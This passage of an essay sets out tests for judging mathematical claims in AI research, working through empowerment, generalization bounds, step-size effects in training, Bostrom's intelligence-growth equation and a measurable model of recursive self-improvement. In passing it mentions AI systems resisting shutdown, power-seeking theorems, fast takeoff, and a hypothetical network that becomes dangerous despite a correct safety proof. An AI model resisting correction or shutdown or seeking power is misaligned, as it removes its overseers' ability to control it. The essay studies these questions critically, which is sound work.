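Some researchers have proposed AI assistants that increase a person's "empowerment". In a world without randomness, this is defined as

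Q = log₂ N

where N is the number of different states the person can bring about in a fixed number of steps. "An assistant that maximizes a person's empowerment helps her" sounds almost true by definition. "An assistant that maximizes Q helps her" doesn't.

A woman who can travel to any of 8 towns has a Q of 3, while a prisoner who can't leave her cell but can turn a dial to any of 1,024 positions has a Q of 10. By this measure, the prisoner has more than three times as much empowerment as the woman.

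Counting only states that make a difference to the person would fix the example, but the modeller would then have to know what she cares about. Part of the measure's appeal was that an assistant could use it without knowing her goals. As with the sheep in Thorstad's Dreamland, the substantive assumption is about which states to treat as different.

The test can detect what Lipton and Steinhardt call suggestive definitions. It doesn't show that a name is wrong, since an author may have a good argument for it. Solow, for example, could have used only the symbol K for capital and still explained that it stood for machines and buildings.

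### Put in real values

Find realistic values for the symbols in the result and calculate the answer. A formula can look informative until someone does this.

A generalization bound is an upper limit on how much worse a model will do on new examples than on its training examples, if both come from the same source. Many classical bounds are of order

√(d/n)

where d is the number of parameters and n is the number of training examples. For a network with a billion parameters and a million examples, this is √1,000, or about 32. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound permits every possible result. Researchers call such a bound vacuous.

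"Of order" leaves out a constant, so 32 isn't an exact figure. But the constant would have to be less than about 1/32 for the bound to rule anything out. If the constant is 1, reducing the bound to 0.1 takes 100 billion examples.

The formula also gets one important trend wrong. Its bound gets worse as a network grows, even though larger networks often do better on new examples.

Other bounds replace the number of parameters with the length of the shortest available description of the network. If that description takes b bits in a code fixed before training, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

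error on new examples − error on training examples ≤ √( (b·ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

Take a million examples again and set δ to 0.05.

| Description of the billion-parameter network | Bits | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Every parameter in 16 bits | 16 billion | 74 |
| A compressed version | 100,000 | 0.19 |

The second bound would be useful if anyone could compress the network that much without ruining it. In 2023 Sanae Lotfi and colleagues used compression to obtain the first non-vacuous bounds for pretrained language models. The compressed models wrote poor text, and the method didn't work for models with billions of parameters. In 2024 they obtained non-vacuous bounds for models as large as Llama 2 70B, partly by treating each token, rather than each document, as a data point.

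These bounds are an advance because they show that a language model has learned patterns that extend beyond its training text. They limit the model's average error in predicting text from the same source. A developer can't use them to predict how the model will behave in an unfamiliar situation or whether it will resist shutdown.

### Relax the critical assumption

A reader can test a result by listing its assumptions, replacing the most doubtful one with a more realistic one, and deriving the result again. If the conclusion changes, the reader can then work out how far the original assumption can fail before that happens. This is one step of a robustness analysis.

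Many theorems about training treat it as a continuous slide down a slope, although real training moves in steps. Suppose the error is 5x², where x is a network's only parameter, so the slope is 10x. In the continuous version, x always moves smoothly towards 0, where the error is lowest. In the real version, each step of size η changes x to

x − η · 10x = (1 − 10η) · x

Starting from x = 1, the results are as follows.

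| Step size η | x after one step | x after ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| 0.15 | −0.5 | 0.001 |
| 0.25 | −1.5 | 58 |

With the largest step size, each update overshoots by more than the one before, and the error grows without limit. The theorem's conclusion that x approaches 0 holds for any step size below 0.2 and fails at 0.2 and above. The assumption that training is continuous is therefore false in all three rows but critical only in the last.

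Kosoy recommends this kind of calculation for applied mathematics. A researcher works out how much the result changes when an assumption fails, then uses outside knowledge to check that the actual failure is small enough. In a real network, the steepness varies between directions and changes during training, so a developer would have to measure it.

The same gap could matter for a safety proof. A participant in another online discussion imagined a team that uses differential equations to prove that training will produce an AI that accepts correction. At one point in training, the loss can decrease in two directions. The equations follow one, but a step of ordinary size takes the network in the other, and it becomes dangerous even though a proof checker would find no error in the team's theorem.

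### Name an observation that the result forbids

A reader can try to describe an observation a researcher could make that would show the result doesn't hold for real systems. If no observation could show this, the result doesn't predict anything about them.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom writes

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving a system, weighted by the quality of that effort, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Lipton and Steinhardt questioned whether intelligence and optimization power are single numbers. Even if they are, the equation has another problem.

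Suppose 100 units of effort raise a system's intelligence by 10 points in a year. Its recalcitrance, the effort divided by the gain, is then 10. If 200 units raise its intelligence by 10 points the following year, recalcitrance has doubled to 20, but if they raise it by 50 points, recalcitrance has fallen to 4. The equation fits any result because recalcitrance is calculated from the result, so it is an identity until someone measures recalcitrance separately.

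Predictions require further assumptions about how the two terms change, and Bostrom adds some when he derives growth curves. We can let intelligence, I, start at 1 and effort grow in proportion to it.

| Recalcitrance | Growth equation | I at time 0.9 | What happens later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises in proportion to I | dI/dt = 1 | 1.9 | Steady growth |
| Stays constant | dI/dt = I | 2.5 | Exponential growth |
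| Falls in proportion to 1/I | dI/dt = I² | 10 | Infinite at time 1 |

Everything that distinguishes a slow improvement from an explosion comes from the first column, and Bostrom's equation is compatible with all three rows.

Cunningham and colleagues face the same problem but define their terms so that people can measure them. For example, the training time needed to match the language model GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. They calculate that progress would accelerate by itself if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the actual figure since coding agents arrived is about 9%.

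According to the model, AI progress should slow down if the figure stayed at 9% and outside inputs stopped growing. Faster progress under those conditions would count against the model or its estimates. This prediction is hard to test now because computing power keeps growing. Rapid progress alone isn't enough to refute it. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows in a similar model that progress can be rapid without being self-amplifying, and that it can become self-amplifying before anyone sees an acceleration. The paper suggests measuring, among other things, how well improvements carry over to successor systems and how quickly research gets harder.

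The gap between 9% and 15% is also much less certain than the algebra. The lower figure comes from engineers' reported gains in productivity, and Cunningham and colleagues think it has been rising. In a July note for METR (2026), a research organization that evaluates AI systems, two of the nine authors called the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and said they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The index is a single number, so part of Lipton and Steinhardt's objection still applies. The paper allows for this by separating "narrow" skill at AI research from "broad" skill at other valuable work, and notes that the first could accelerate without the second.

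### Where the tests mislead

A theory can fail every test and still become useful later. When Alan Turing described a universal computing machine in 1936, none existed whose behavior his results could predict, but engineers later built them. The bounds of order √(d/n) give little information about large networks, but they are part of the research that led to the non-vacuous ones.

Theory often comes after practice. People gambled for thousands of years before anyone had a theory of probability, and central banks are older than macroeconomics. The famous cases where theory came first are a biased sample, because few people remember the theories that never found a use. The chance that a theorem will matter later is a reason to fund the work, but not to believe what a paper claims about today's systems.

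The deletion test is vulnerable to hindsight. Once a theorem has established an answer, someone can usually explain it in words, which makes the mathematics look unnecessary. For example, it is now easy to explain in words how small, well-timed pushes build up into a large swing. A fairer test uses the verbal arguments people gave before they knew the theorem. The power-seeking theorems pass this test because of the one-way street.

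Requiring the mathematics to rule out some observation is too strict a test for counterexamples such as the off-switch game, which can refute a universal claim without predicting what any trained network will do. A critic should therefore decide what kind of claim a theorem is meant to support before choosing a test. Bostrom's equation is also modestly useful as a reminder that effort and difficulty are separate questions, as long as nobody treats it as evidence for a fast takeoff.

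Passing the tests doesn't make a claim true. The condition on elasticities passes the deletion test and has measurable terms, but better data on a single number could still change the conclusion that AI progress is not yet self-sustaining.
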